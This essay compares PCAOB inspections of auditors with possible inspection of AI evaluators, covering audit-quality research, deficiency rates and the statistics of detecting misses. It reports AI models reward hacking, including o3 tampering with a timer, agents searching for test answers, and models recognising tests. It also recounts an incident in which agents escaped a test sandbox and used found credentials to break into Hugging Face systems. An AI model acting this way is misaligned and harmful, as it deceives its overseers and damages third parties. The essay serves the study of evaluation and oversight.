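- **Timing.** Aobdia and colleagues used the PCAOB's own inspection data and found that audits with more of the work done before the year end went wrong less often. A study of one global firm's records agreed. Early work probably helps because it leaves time to deal with whatever turns up.
- **Turnover.** Ma and colleagues (2024) found that departures of individual auditors from the big American firms went with more corrections to clients' accounts. In Belgium, abnormal turnover did more damage than the ordinary kind.
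- **Workload.** Several studies, mostly from outside the United States, found that very long hours, such as weeks of over 60 hours, harm audits. Goodwin and Wu found no relation between how busy a partner was and the quality of the work, perhaps because firms give the most clients to the partners who can cope.
- **Partner involvement.** Kim (2021) found better audits in Korea where partners were more involved. In American data, Christensen and colleagues found no link between quality and the time partners were spending on other audits.
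- **Experience.** Lee, Nagy and Zimmerman (2019) found no link between an American partner's experience and audit quality. A study in Taiwan did find one, and two in China disagreed.
- **Training.** In Norway, partners with more training hours put in more effort and judged more accurately which clients would fail. In Spain, García-Blandon and colleagues (2020) found that only a partner's specialised knowledge made a difference.

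These studies come from different countries and use imperfect proxies for quality, so none is strong evidence on its own. Together they suggest that signs of strain, such as exhausted staff, high turnover and work left until late, are more informative about quality than signs of abundance, such as long careers.

Regulators have also tried making one person answerable for the work. Since 2009, the partner in charge of a British audit has had to sign the report by name. Carcello and Li (2013) found that discretionary accruals then fell and auditors qualified more opinions, though fees rose. When the United States began to require firms to name the partner in 2017, Cunningham, Li, Stein and Wright (2019) found no consistent change in audit quality. The results may differ because American partners are named on a separate form instead of signing the report. American partners also already faced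 PCAOB inspections and lawsuits, so naming them could have added less accountability.

### Whether the counts are comparable and honest

Two firms can report the same average experience when one has a team of ten-year veterans and the other has a few people near retirement and many beginners. The PCAOB responded by fixing the formula for every metric, which would have stopped firms from defining metrics differently but would still have hidden whatever the formulas left out, such as how experience is spread across a team. PwC objected that a fixed list of metrics could not keep up with changes in technology. That objection is stronger for AI evaluation, where a team that uses AI agents to write tests and read transcripts may log very few hours and still test extensively.

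Publishing a count also gives people a reason to improve it. When the PCAOB chose its 28 candidates in 2015, it considered whether firms would "manage to measure". In 2024 it expected some of this and mostly welcomed it, since a firm might try to win clients by moving staff to where they were needed or by providing more training. The incentive would probably have been strong, because in an experiment by Ahn, Lunawat and Wellmeyer (2024), participants playing finance chiefs, directors and investors preferred auditors with better metrics and were willing to pay more for them.

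However, a firm can improve a count in ways that don't improve the audit. A partner can charge more hours to a job without thinking harder about it, and training hours are a doubtful sign of learning in a profession where staff at several large firms have cheated on training exams. Nearly all the studies described above used figures that clients and investors could not see, so auditors had no reason to make them look better. The links that researchers found, such as the one between early work and better audits, might weaken if firms competed on these figures.

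### What counts as an input to an AI evaluation

AI evaluators have no agreed list of inputs. The most discussed input is access, which *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides into access to the model, information about it, and time. With "black-box" access, the evaluator can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the chain of thought. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. "White-box" access gives full access to the internals and includes the ability to train the model further. Evaluators get anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

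Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. They designed the levels to clarify the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. They also argue that more access should reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. Evaluators with more time can repair a broken test and run it again, and those who know how the developer tested its own model can look for what the developer overlooked. The argument is persuasive, but it is mainly about what access makes possible. Counting how many more problems evaluators actually find at each level would provide much stronger evidence, but nobody has done this.

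Computing budget is the input whose effect is easiest to work out. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of test runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in *n* runs is:

P(seen at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour appears on average once in 1,000 runs, an evaluator has about a 26% chance of seeing it in 300 runs and about a 95% chance in 3,000. An evaluator who can do only a few hundred runs therefore can't confidently claim that the behaviour is absent. Better prompts can reduce the number of runs needed. If they provoke the behaviour once in 100 runs, the evaluator has about a 95% chance of seeing it in only 300. If the prompts never provoke the behaviour, the evaluator won't see it however many runs they do.

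A shortage of other inputs can likewise show that an evaluation was inadequate for some purpose, but an ample supply doesn't show that it was good.

| Input | What too little rules out | What plenty fails to show |
|---|---|---|
| Person-hours | Reading enough records to notice something unexpected | That anyone read them carefully |
| Days of access | Designing tests for this model, then correcting and repeating them | That the evaluator spent the days on the questions that matter |
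| Computing budget | Detecting rare behaviour | That the tests could provoke it |
| Domain experts | Judging whether, for example, an answer about a pathogen would really help an attacker | That the conclusion reflects what the experts thought |
| Depth of access | Checking good behaviour against what happens inside the model | That the evaluator could interpret what it saw |
| Accreditation | Relying on an outside check of the evaluator's procedures | That the evaluator can find a hidden fault in a frontier model |

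Accreditation means that a recognised body has checked an organisation's competence to do a certain kind of assessment. It is the most developed of these inputs, but for audits of management systems rather than tests of models. Private certifiers assess companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers, covering the competence of their auditors and how they decide how much time an audit needs. Rules on auditor time make it harder for a certifier to win business by offering a quick and superficial visit. But auditors spend most of that time on policies, responsibilities and records. A certifier could follow the rules without sending any prompts to a model, so a certificate is poor evidence about whether that model is dangerous.

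Expertise is harder to certify than time spent. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to embed several organisations across the main areas of risk, each with deep technical expertise in its own area. It also calls for openness about evaluators' methods and the nature of their access. The number of experts matters less than whether their expertise fits the question, since five computer security specialists can't replace one virologist in assessing the risk of a biological weapon.

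### Whether access is evidence

By September 2026, several leading developers had promised to let outside evaluators see their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that this access produces useful results. There is a good case for the objection in its title. An evaluator working inside the company can still examine the wrong system, misread the logs or accept a friendly engineer's plausible explanation without checking it. If a developer truthfully announces that outsiders saw everything, readers may wrongly assume that the outsiders found no problems.

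Evaluators reply that even a skilled tester can't see some problems from outside. Apollo Research argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every internal use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. Testers can't find this out by prompting the finished model, however many prompts they use. Some models also recognise tests, as Argon did, and Apollo Research (2026) concluded in May that evaluators therefore need white-box access.

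These positions are compatible. An evaluator's chance of finding a problem is the chance that it has access to the evidence, multiplied by the chance that it recognises the evidence when it sees it. Suppose an outside evaluator can see the evidence for 40% of a developer's serious problems and recognises all of it, while an insider can see the evidence for 90% but recognises only a third of what it sees. The outsider finds 40% of the problems and the insider finds 30%, but only the insider could find more without being given more access.

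Input measures would therefore be useful for setting minimums that depend on the claim. A few days of black-box testing may be enough to show that a model readily gives dangerous answers, because one clear example proves the point. Showing that the model is not sabotaging its developer's research requires far more, including records of how the company uses the model internally and people who can recognize sabotage in those records.

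## What inspections of auditors find and what the findings mean

Finding out what an auditor did requires reading its files, not just counting its hours. Inspectors at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) read these files and publish more than 150 reports a year. Their work shows what inspectors can learn from an auditor's files and how hard it is to turn the findings into a score.

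### How the PCAOB inspects an audit

The PCAOB inspects six firms every year because of how many listed companies they audit: the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) and the smaller BDO and Grant Thornton. It inspects most other firms at least once every three years. Its *2026 Inspection Procedures* sets out the steps of an inspection.

The inspectors choose which audits to review, and the audit firm has no say. They pick most of them because the company's accounts seem more likely than usual to contain a material error, and some at random so that firms cannot predict which audits will be reviewed. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits. The inspectors chose 48 by risk and 12 at random, and a team that studies new concerns, such as audit work sent to offshore centres, chose the other four.

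Inspectors then read part of each file, usually the part where a mistake is most likely or would matter most. At Deloitte, they looked at revenue in 51 of the 64 audits and at inventory in 22. They read the working papers for the areas they select and interview the people who did the work. If something seems to be missing, they discuss it with the firm and look at any further documents. If they still see a problem, they send the firm a written comment form, and the firm can reply.

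An audit firm has 30 days to contest a draft inspection report with the PCAOB's board, and it can then ask the SEC to review the final report before it becomes public, according to *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), an analysis on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog.

Part I.A of the published report lists the audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts or on the company's internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep errors out of its accounts. The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits listed in Part I.A. Part I.B lists other breaches of the standards, such as missing wording in the auditor's report, and Part I.C covers possible breaches of the independence rules. Part II contains criticisms of the firm's quality control system, which by law stay secret unless the firm fails to fix the problems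 within 12 months.

Three of the 64 Deloitte audits appeared in Part I.A, and all three involved revenue:

- At a consumer goods company, Deloitte tested no controls over the prices that some business units used to record revenue. It had relied on those controls when it decided how many transactions to test, so its sample was too small.
- At a materials company, Deloitte had identified revenue as a fraud risk but used the company's own report on customer discounts without checking that the report was accurate. It also had no reasonable basis for its assumptions about bad debts.
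- At a financial company, some revenue depended on the date a contract took effect. Deloitte tested no controls over the accuracy of those dates.

### Why a deficiency does not mean the accounts were wrong

The inspectors did not conclude that Deloitte's opinion was wrong in any of the three cases. The financial company may have entered every contract date correctly, but Deloitte could easily have missed an error if there was one. A Part I.A finding is therefore evidence about the first half of DeAngelo's definition, the auditor's chance of discovering a problem, in one area of one audit.

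Inspectors can seldom go further, because they see only what the auditor kept and what the company has published, and cannot question the company's managers or examine its books. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the accounting firms, notes in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that only one of the 312 audits reviewed at the six firms in 2025 led to a correction of the accounts. Thirty-nine of the 312 were in Part I.A. This fits the longer record that Doxey and colleagues describe, in which deficient audits greatly outnumber corrected accounts.

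A clean inspection is equally weak evidence of audit quality. Inspectors do not review most of each audit file, and the PCAOB warns that it does not design inspections to find every deficiency in the audits it reviews or to serve as a "balanced report card".

### The fall in deficiency rates

The combined rate for the Big Four was 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021, 26% in both 2022 and 2023, and 20% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. It fell to 8% in 2025, according to results the PCAOB published in August 2026. The counts below come from Ho and Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, and Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

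| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 (21%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 37% of 59 | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| PwC | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| BDO | 25 of 29 (86%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Grant Thornton | 15 of 28 (54%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |

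EY's rate had the most striking fall among the Big Four. The range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with its sample (the 95% confidence interval) was about 18% to 41% in 2024 and about 1% to 13% in 2025. These ranges do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation. The Columbia analysis puts the odds of such a fall by chance at 1 in 6,000. Its author had the AI model Claude calculate this figure and then checked it. An exact test on the same counts that allows for a change in either direction gives about 1 in 1,800, which supports the same conclusion.

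Smaller differences deserve much less attention. In 2025, Deloitte had three deficient audits and PwC had six, out of 64 sampled at each firm, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

These calculations treat the 64 audits as a random sample, but the inspectors chose most of them for their risk. If they chose easier audits in 2025, the deficiency rate would fall even if the firm had not improved. The audits picked at random avoid this problem, but there are too few of them. None of the 12 Deloitte audits picked at random in 2025 was deficient, but that would happen about 7% of the time even if a fifth of all Deloitte's audits were deficient. The PCAOB cautions that its results are not necessarily comparable between firms or over time.

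### Better audits or a more lenient inspector

EY attributed its inspection result directly to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Center for Audit Quality also sees progress across the profession, but says nobody should use the inspection reports to rank firms.

The Columbia analysis questions the Big Four's 2025 rate of 8%. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the rate would have been 17%, or 14% based on the two most recent years. Over the same period, the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it shrink its staff. The dates on the reports also look odd. A year earlier, all four Big Four reports had carried the same date, but this time Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. The analysis suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings that the inspectors had proposed, but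 acknowledges that this is speculation about a secret process.

Other evidence suggests a gentler regulator. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and its fines fell by half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). It had finished most of those cases before its chair was forced out in July 2025. Audit regulators elsewhere did not see the same improvement. Findings rose slightly again in the 2025 survey by the international forum of audit regulators, which calls the trend troubling, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

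But the timing counts against the theory that the new board removed the findings. In September 2025, the PCAOB's acting chair told investors that early results showed fewer serious flaws at the six largest firms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025). The new chairman took office the following February. At least part of the fall therefore appeared in the inspectors' initial findings, although they may already have felt pressure from the SEC. The inspectors had not become lenient with everyone, since they faulted 66% of the brokerage firm audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

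The 8% rate also looks less unusual compared with the years before 2022, the first year in the Columbia analysis's trend. The Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020, and Deloitte's was 4%.

The Columbia author also complained that the PCAOB had published no study of the improvement. In October, the PCAOB released a staff report that found continued improvement across a broad range of firms (Bramwell 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). This only partly answers the complaint, because the report comes from the PCAOB itself, whose consistency is in doubt.

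Audits probably did improve, but nobody outside the PCAOB can estimate by how much. The published deficiency rate combines the effects of the auditors' work, the choice of audits and the inspectors' strictness. To check whether their strictness has changed, inspectors could re-grade a fixed set of old files every year without knowing the original grades. If they begin to pass files that earlier inspectors failed, the standard has become more lenient. The Columbia author suggests a quicker check, in which the board members who oversee a company's auditor ask the firm how its draft inspection report differed from the final one.

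### What research on inspections has found

The evidence that inspections improve audits is fairly good, even if the deficiency rate is a poor way to compare firms. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it could not, because some countries, including China, did not allow inspections. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. These differences were absent before the PCAOB gained access, which makes it less likely that they merely reflect differences between countries.

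DeFond and Lennox (2017) studied how auditors respond to a bad inspection by comparing each accounting firm with itself in other years, while allowing for changes that affected all firms. When inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm later issued more adverse opinions on controls. It issued more of them to clients whose accounts were misstated at the time, which suggests that the increase was not mere caution. Fees also rose, which suggests that the auditors did extra work.

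Neither study shows that an inspector's verdict on a particular audit is right. Aobdia (2019) comes closer, using confidential data to compare 15 academic measures of audit quality with the PCAOB's verdicts on individual audits and with the accounting firms' own internal reviews. The verdicts were most clearly associated with later corrections to the accounts, whether the client had narrowly avoided reporting a loss, and audit fees. Several other popular measures had little relation to them. So inspectors are detecting something that also shows up in the accounts, but researchers and inspectors would often disagree about which audits are worst.

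Inspectors and auditors also disagree about how much evidence is enough, and the public cannot find out how often. When the PCAOB drops a finding after a firm objects, it routinely agrees to keep that part of the firm's response confidential, so readers don't learn which objections succeeded. The published responses are often bland. BDO, for example, said only that it had evaluated the matters and taken appropriate action. This secrecy matters because, if competent people often disagree, a finding of deficiency depends partly on who reviewed the file.

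### The plan to inspect systems

The PCAOB intends to change what it inspects. In June 2026, its chairman, Logothetis, said inspectors currently choose a "non-statistical sample" of audits and infer from it how well a firm's whole system of quality control works, which he called a limitation (*PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*). He wants inspectors to examine the system directly and use individual audits mainly to confirm how it operates, because audit quality "is produced by systems, not by isolated engagements".

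His examples support part of the argument. At Arthur Andersen, he said, people sometimes knew the right accounting answer, but the firm did not make sure that it prevailed. In the case of Adelphia, a cable company that collapsed in 2002, the auditor's system had correctly marked the client as risky and assigned a special reviewer. According to the government's allegations, the review did not effectively control the audit's outcome despite that warning. But the case also shows the danger of his plan. An inspector who looked only at the system might have approved of it, and would have had to read the audit file to see that it had failed.

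The new inspections will be based on QC 1000, a standard that requires each firm to design controls around its own risks and to reassess them every year. The board voted in September to ease the standard's requirements (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The SEC approved the changes in November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

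PCAOB inspectors might in future review 10 to 25 randomly chosen audits at a large firm they consider lower-risk and 25 to 60 at a higher-risk one, plus others chosen for particular risks, according to staff discussion slides that the board has not endorsed. A random sample larger than the 12 audits picked at Deloitte would reveal more about a firm's audits as a whole. But if inspectors found no deficiencies in 10 random audits, up to about 30% of the firm's audits could still be deficient.

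The changes proposed in the slides would also abolish Part I.A. The most serious category would become "audit failure", for audits in which the firm needs to do more work to support its opinion. Some findings that now count towards the deficiency rate would move to a milder category, "improvement required". The share of audits in the worst category could then fall without any change in the auditors' work, so comparisons with the figures for 2020 to 2025 would be unreliable.

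The public also sees least about firms' quality control systems, because criticism of them is initially confidential by law. Logothetis said that he does not intend to make the reports less transparent. The accounting firms have wanted a change in this direction. The Center for Audit Quality's *Comment Letter on PCAOB Strategic Priorities* (2026) asked for inspections built around QC 1000 and reports that focus on material matters. Grant Thornton, a third of whose inspected audits were deficient in 2025, asked the board to revise the framework for Part I.A. The firms' support for the change is a reason to keep publishing the old measure beside the new one for a few years, though it does not make the change wrong.

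### What an inspector of AI evaluations would read

An inspector of AI evaluators could work in much the same way, choosing some finished evaluations and asking for their files. The most valuable part of a file would be the transcripts, which record everything the model read, wrote and did in each test run.

| Record | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|
| Dated protocol | Whether the evaluator fixed its questions and pass marks before it saw any results |
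| Test code and settings | Whether the scoring program counts the right thing, and whether the evaluator tested the model named in the report |
| Full transcripts | Whether each success was a real solution and each failure a real inability |
| Elicitation attempts | How hard the evaluator tried to bring out the dangerous behaviour, and why it stopped |
| Discarded runs | Whether the evaluator had good reasons for leaving them out, and whether they would change the result |
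| Drafts with the developer's comments | Which conclusions changed after the developer saw them, and on what grounds |

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep nearly all of this. They ask for records detailed enough for another auditor to reproduce the approach, and for written protocols registered before testing begins. They would let the developer correct factual errors in a draft, but would keep its objections and the auditor's answers on file. Those records would help an inspector tell whether the auditor changed a finding to fix an error or to satisfy the developer. If a draft said that a model "sometimes" sabotaged its task and the final report said "rarely", the file should contain a new count of the runs or some other reason for the change.

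Discarded runs need particular attention because leaving them out can greatly change a result, as it did in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator who published only one of METR's three estimates could have supported very different conclusions, depending on which one they chose. An inspector would discover this only by asking for all the runs.

An inspector of AI audits would have one advantage over PCAOB inspectors. PCAOB inspectors see the evidence that the auditor chose to keep in its working papers, but they cannot access the company's books. A transcript is the raw record of a test, so an inspector can rescore it and check whether the result changes. However, even a complete set of transcripts cannot show what the model would have done in a test that nobody ran.

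Reading all 3,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person 500 hours, or about three months. An inspector could instead mix targeted and random selection, as the PCAOB does, reading the most surprising results first and then a random sample. If 100 randomly chosen transcripts contained no scoring errors, the inspector could be fairly confident that fewer than about 3% of all the runs were scored wrongly. AI systems can do a first pass over the rest, but someone then has to check a sample of their verdicts.

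### Cases in which reading the runs changed the result

Researchers have repeatedly found that automatic scores were misleading when they checked what the model had actually done. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan et al., 2024) examined a widely used test in which models repair faults in real software. An agent built on GPT-4 had apparently solved 12.5% of the tasks. The researchers read its successful repairs and found that in about a third, the task description or its comments gave away the solution. Nearly another third had passed only because the automatic checks were too weak. Excluding these repairs reduced the score to 4%.

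*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. In one task that required a faster program, the model tampered with the timer so that its program seemed to finish almost instantly, which the scoring program alone would have recorded as an excellent result. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor et al., 2025) found from agent logs that some agents had searched the internet for the test itself instead of solving the problem.

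Reading a model's runs can also show that its score was too low. When METR reviewed GPT-4o's failed runs in 2024, it judged that many had failed because of faults, such as giving up abruptly, that a little more training might fix. Reporting them simply as failures would have made the model seem safer than it was, because the developer, or someone who stole the model, could have fixed those faults with little effort.

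Sometimes a score is accurate but does not support the claim people base on it. In another METR study from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 software tasks and passed the automatic tests on 38% of its attempts. METR's reviewers then read some of the code and found none of it usable as it stood, often because it lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own. Treating 38% as the share of programming work the model could do unaided would greatly overestimate its ability.

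In most of these cases, the evaluators found the problem in their own results. A good inspector would therefore begin by asking whether the evaluator read its transcripts, how it chose which ones to read, and what it changed as a result. These cases do not show how common such errors are, because evaluators rarely publish transcript reviews that confirm the score.

### A proposed inspector for AI evaluators

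Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, accredit evaluators, inspect their work and publish its analysis, and it could fine evaluators or withdraw their accreditation. A government would give final approval to its standards. The nonprofit could pay more than government salaries, which would help it recruit people whom AI companies also want. They cite American precedents for private organisations with public authority, including FINRA, which oversees securities brokers, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the electricity grid.

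They want the designers of this body to look for indicators of audit quality that are hard to game, and for good inspection methods, such as having a separate auditor repeat the work with the same access. They do not offer a finished list. The measures they want watchdogs to use now include whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and whether reports describe their methods fully enough for others to reproduce them. Findings from transcripts would probably be harder to game than most input measures. An evaluator can easily log extra hours but would struggle to invent thousands of consistent transcripts, especially if the developer's servers held records to check them against.

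Since legislation may take years, Brundage and colleagues also suggest that developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers immediately start paying for independent assessments of auditors, with public reports at least every quarter. However, developers would then be paying for inspections of the evaluators who examine them.

The most serious objection is that the inspector will be captured, either by the firms it inspects or by its own supervisor. KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB was about to inspect, and more recently the SEC, which supervises the PCAOB, replaced most of its board and cut its budget. The suspicion that these changes affected the 2025 results has made the results less useful, whether or not it is correct. Brundage and colleagues would give the AI body several sources of funding, strict rules on conflicts of interest and many board members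 from outside the industry, and would let more than one government appoint and remove board members. These safeguards would make capture harder, but they may be difficult to obtain because the United States, where most frontier developers are based, might not give foreign governments a say over a body that can punish American evaluators.

It is also difficult to find inspectors who are both expert and independent. Logothetis spent more than four decades in the audit profession, and Congress requires exactly two of the PCAOB's five board members to be accountants, so the majority are not. AI has far fewer people who can judge whether an evaluator tried hard enough to provoke a dangerous behaviour, and many of them have worked for a developer or an evaluator.

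Cost is a weaker objection, because a new body would have little to inspect. The PCAOB reads parts of a few hundred audits out of thousands, whereas an inspector of AI evaluations could open the file of every major evaluation in a year. The body would still need expensive expert inspectors, and it would have only a handful of evaluators over which to spread its fixed costs.

The lack of standards is harder to overcome. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI auditing has no accepted criteria to match the detailed standards PCAOB inspectors apply. They also warn that rigid rules could reduce audits to box-ticking, and that standards usually change over years while AI changes within months. They propose keeping the goals stable and letting the methods change. That is sensible, but an inspector with only general goals will have trouble defending a finding that an evaluator disputes.

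A new inspector could avoid much of this trouble by starting with questions that don't require deciding how much evidence is enough. It could check whether the reported score follows from the transcripts, whether the evaluator disclosed any runs it left out, and whether the evaluator followed its own protocol. The inspector should also publish its findings for each evaluation separately and wait to report deficiency rates until it has many more cases. If it found one deficient evaluation among five from the same evaluator, the 95% interval for that evaluator's underlying deficiency rate would run from about 0.5% to 72%.

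## Judging evaluators by what happens later

An inspector can fault an audit whose conclusion was right, or pass one that got it wrong. The alternative is to wait and see which conclusions turn out to be wrong. Accounting researchers mostly look for restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. A material restatement means the auditor approved accounts that were wrong. Researchers also count enforcement actions, in which a regulator accuses the auditor of breaking the rules, and lawsuits, in which investors who lost money make a similar accusation.

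The closest counterpart in AI is an incident in which a model causes harm, or nearly does, after an evaluator gave it a clean report. A developer can also revise its own safety claim, much as a company restates its accounts. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how, in August 2026, Anthropic downgraded its own February verdict and disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. METR's review of the February report covered automated research, so the filter lapse does not count against that review.

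### How well restatements track failed audits

Nobody has a list of bad audits, but Rajgopal and colleagues built the closest substitute from formal accusations. They used SEC enforcement releases about the audits of 141 companies and investors' lawsuits over the audits of 153, excluding dismissed suits. They sorted the accusations into 45 types. The most common was failure to gather enough evidence (200 cases), followed by lack of professional care (177), a wrong opinion (156), poor planning and supervision (126), lack of independence from the client (122) and failure to understand the client's internal controls (106).

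They then tested whether 14 measures popular with researchers predicted each of these six accusations. For comparison, they used between 2,552 and 4,599 company-years in which the SEC or investors had accused the managers but not the auditor. This was a sensible choice because those companies also had unreliable accounts, so a measure had to detect bad auditing, not just bad bookkeeping.

Restatements did best, predicting all six accusations both alone and when Rajgopal and colleagues put all the measures into one regression. Total accruals, roughly the part of profit that has not yet arrived as cash, also predicted all six alone but only one in the joint regression. Five of the six accusations were less common where the auditor earned a larger share of its fees from the audit, and where it specialised in the client's industry in that city.

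Restatements were also associated with PCAOB inspectors' verdicts in Aobdia's comparison. The two studies' findings conflict on companies that report a very small profit, which researchers often read as a sign that managers nudged the figures above zero. Aobdia linked these small profits to the inspectors' verdicts, whereas Rajgopal and colleagues found that such companies' auditors faced fewer accusations. Both studies support restatements, which makes them the best-supported outcome measure in auditing.

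The evidence is somewhat circular, though, because a restatement may prompt investors to sue. The comparison group reduces this problem, since many of those companies presumably restated their accounts too. Almost all the lawsuits were settled, so no court established whether the accusations were true.

An outcome can be a good predictor of negligence and still be weak evidence that a particular audit was negligent. Suppose an industry has 1,000 competent audits and ten negligent ones, and restatements follow 5% of the competent audits and half of the negligent ones. Of the 55 restatements, only five, or one in eleven, follow negligent audits. The other five negligent audits are not followed by restatements, so checking restatements would miss them.

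### Whether accredited hospitals do better

Health researchers have used patient outcomes to test outside inspections of hospitals. An American hospital that wants payment from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, can choose inspection by a private accreditor or a state agency. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam et al., 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected, using the records of about 4.2 million Medicare patients with any of 15 common medical conditions or six surgical ones.

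| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Accredited hospitals had significantly fewer medical readmissions, but their patients rated them slightly lower. The difference in medical deaths did not meet the significance threshold that Lam and colleagues had set in advance. Hospitals that used the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor, did no better than those that used other accreditors.

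These results only weakly support accreditation, but they do not show that inspection is useless, because every hospital in the study was inspected in some way. The hospitals also chose their type of inspection, so the small differences could reflect the kind of hospital that seeks accreditation. The study's great advantage was its millions of patients, which let Lam and colleagues estimate a difference in death rates of less than half a percentage point. No record of AI evaluations is nearly that large.

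### Why a spotless record proves little

Suppose an evaluator misses a serious problem in 5% of the releases it examines, and every miss eventually becomes public. The chance that it has no known miss after ten releases is 60% (0.95¹⁰). For an evaluator with a miss rate of 15%, the chance is still 20% (0.85¹⁰). Ten releases without a known miss therefore raise the odds that an evaluator is the better of the two by a factor of only three.

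The same arithmetic gives the highest miss rate that is reasonably compatible with a spotless record. Setting the chance of no misses at 5%:

(1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.05, so r ≈ 26%

An evaluator that misses a serious problem in a quarter of the releases it evaluates could plausibly have no known misses after ten releases. It would need 59 releases without a miss to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate was below 5%. Comparing two evaluators takes even more releases. If their true miss rates were 5% and 15%, researchers would need about 140 releases from each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

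Those figures are optimistic because many misses are never discovered. If only half are discovered, the worse evaluator has a 46% chance of having no known misses after ten releases, rather than 20%.

An evaluator's record also depends on whose models it examines. An evaluator that detects nothing will miss a problem in 5% of releases if 5% of the models have one, and so will an evaluator that detects two-thirds of problems if 15% of its models have one. Harm may also come from a later update or a stolen copy of the model.

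An evaluator's or auditor's most useful work may leave no failure to count. An auditor who persuades a company to correct its accounts before publication prevents a restatement. If an evaluator warns of a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it, no incident follows, and an outsider may conclude that the warning was unnecessary. METR (2026) used a simple method to preserve evidence of its objections when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It expected Anthropic to change the public version, so in May it published its original review alongside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, which let readers see the objections that Anthropic had since dealt with.

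### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards switched off, and it later published a technical report on what happened. AI agents got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and used credentials they found there to break into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They were looking for help with the test tasks. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the incident two days later. A research prototype that OpenAI had not intended to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

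Apollo Research argues that testing the final model could not have caught the problem, which is hard to dispute in the prototype's case. A developer that does not plan to release a model has no reason to send outsiders a final version. Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, made the general point in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026): "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

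The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, because an outside evaluator did test that model. METR (2026) lists its pre-release evaluation in its June progress report, the month before the attack. METR mainly tried to estimate the model's time horizon, not whether OpenAI could contain a group of agents. Even so, its report drew attention to the model's cheating, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also looking for answers. Counting the incident as a miss on METR's record would penalize an evaluator that had published something close to a warning.

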